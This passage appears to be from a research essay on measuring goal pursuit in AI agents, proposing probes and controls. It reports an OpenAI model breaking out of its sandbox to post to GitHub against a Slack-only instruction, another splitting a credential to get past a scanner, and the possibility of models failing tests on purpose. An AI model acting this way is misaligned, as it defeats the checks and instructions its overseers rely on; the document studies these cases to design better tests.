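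Dung's dimensions only partly match the patient studies, because none covers following a plan or remembering an intention. Someone who planned well and then drifted and someone who never adopted the goal would presumably both score low on goal-directedness. He drew the dimensions from theories of agency, so they clarify what people mean by "agency" but don't show which traits vary independently. He expects long-range planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. The architect is a counterexample in people, but one man can't show how strong the correlation is, and it may be stronger in machines.

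### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure that shows why the distinctions matter. OpenAI had given an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the challenge's instructions required submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted to GitHub.

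The Slack instruction could have failed in at least three ways. The model might have forgotten it. The instruction might have been outcompeted, meaning that the model still had it but the GitHub instruction had more influence at the moment of posting. Or it might have been outweighed, so that the model took it fully into account and went ahead because completing the challenge counted for more. Each explanation predicts something different:

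| | Asked "Where may you post?" | Reminded just before posting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Doesn't mention the Slack rule | Keeps to Slack | Repeat the instruction, or train the model to retain it |
| Outcompeted | Says "only Slack" | Keeps to Slack | Say in advance which instruction takes priority, and bring it up at the point of action |
| Outweighed | Says "only Slack" | Still posts to GitHub | Change what training rewards, block access and monitor the run |

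Asking a patient such a question may remind him of the rule. With a model, researchers can copy the run just before the upload, question one copy, remind another and leave a third alone. They would need many copies in each condition, because identical copies can behave differently.

OpenAI's account of the incident leaves open which explanation is right. The hour of effort makes a momentary lapse unlikely, and the sandbox might have reminded the model that outside posting was forbidden. But a model that had lost the Slack rule could have treated the sandbox as a technical obstacle. Or the model might have misunderstood the rule, for example by taking it to cover only progress reports, in which case the remedy would be clearer wording.

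Another incident fits "outweighed" better. A scanner blocked a model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so reminding it that the scanner existed would have been pointless.

OpenAI paused access and then applied several remedies. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training this ability kept them within bounds for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but because the remedies were applied together, nobody can tell which one was responsible.

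Earlier models had also tried to submit their results to GitHub, but gave up when they couldn't get out of the sandbox. Counting only successful posts would have made them look more obedient than they were. Any test of goal pursuit therefore needs to control for whether the system was able to do the task and whether it was able to misbehave.

### A test battery

Each probe below creates conditions in which one capacity should fail. Its control removes the demand on that capacity and keeps the rest of the task as similar as possible. A model that fails both the probe and the control may simply be unable to do the task.

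| Capacity | Probe | Control that rules out inability |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a known requirement | Give several rules at once, one of which applies only occasionally | Give the occasional rule alone |
| Planning | Ask for a complete plan that meets several constraints, before any action | Ask what each single action does, and whether a finished plan meets the constraints |
| Following a plan | Supply a plan for dividing limited time among several jobs, with no signal to switch | Signal each switch |
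| Goal maintenance | Hand over a long record of work toward a different goal | Present the same decision without the record |
| Prospective memory | Request one action after a later event, and fill the interval with other work | When the event occurs, ask whether there is anything to do |
| Resisting cues | Place a useless but inviting object near the route to the goal | Remove the object |
| Starting | Assign a standing duty, such as keeping a folder in order, and let the need arise without a request | Ask for the work directly |
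| Persisting | Let a nearly finished piece of work collapse | Ask for the same work again from the beginning |

Versions of two of these probes already exist. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, one grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it, so the key affected the choice of route more than success. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and recorded whether they tried again. They warn that language models can get stuck repeating an action, so a persistence test should also include a case where trying again is pointless.

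The test of whether a system starts acting without being asked is the least like its human equivalent, because a language model produces nothing until a program runs it. The tester therefore has to run the model at intervals without asking for anything in particular.

The controls also have weaknesses. A prompt meant as a reminder may also supply information, so it should contain as little information as possible, like Manly's tones. Arghal and colleagues also note that a model with its own goals might deliberately fail a test to serve them. If it did this on the control, its unwillingness would look like inability.

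The battery lists capacities identified in people, and several rows may measure the same trait in machines. To show that two rows measure separate traits, researchers would need two models that both pass the controls and show a double dissociation across several versions of each test.
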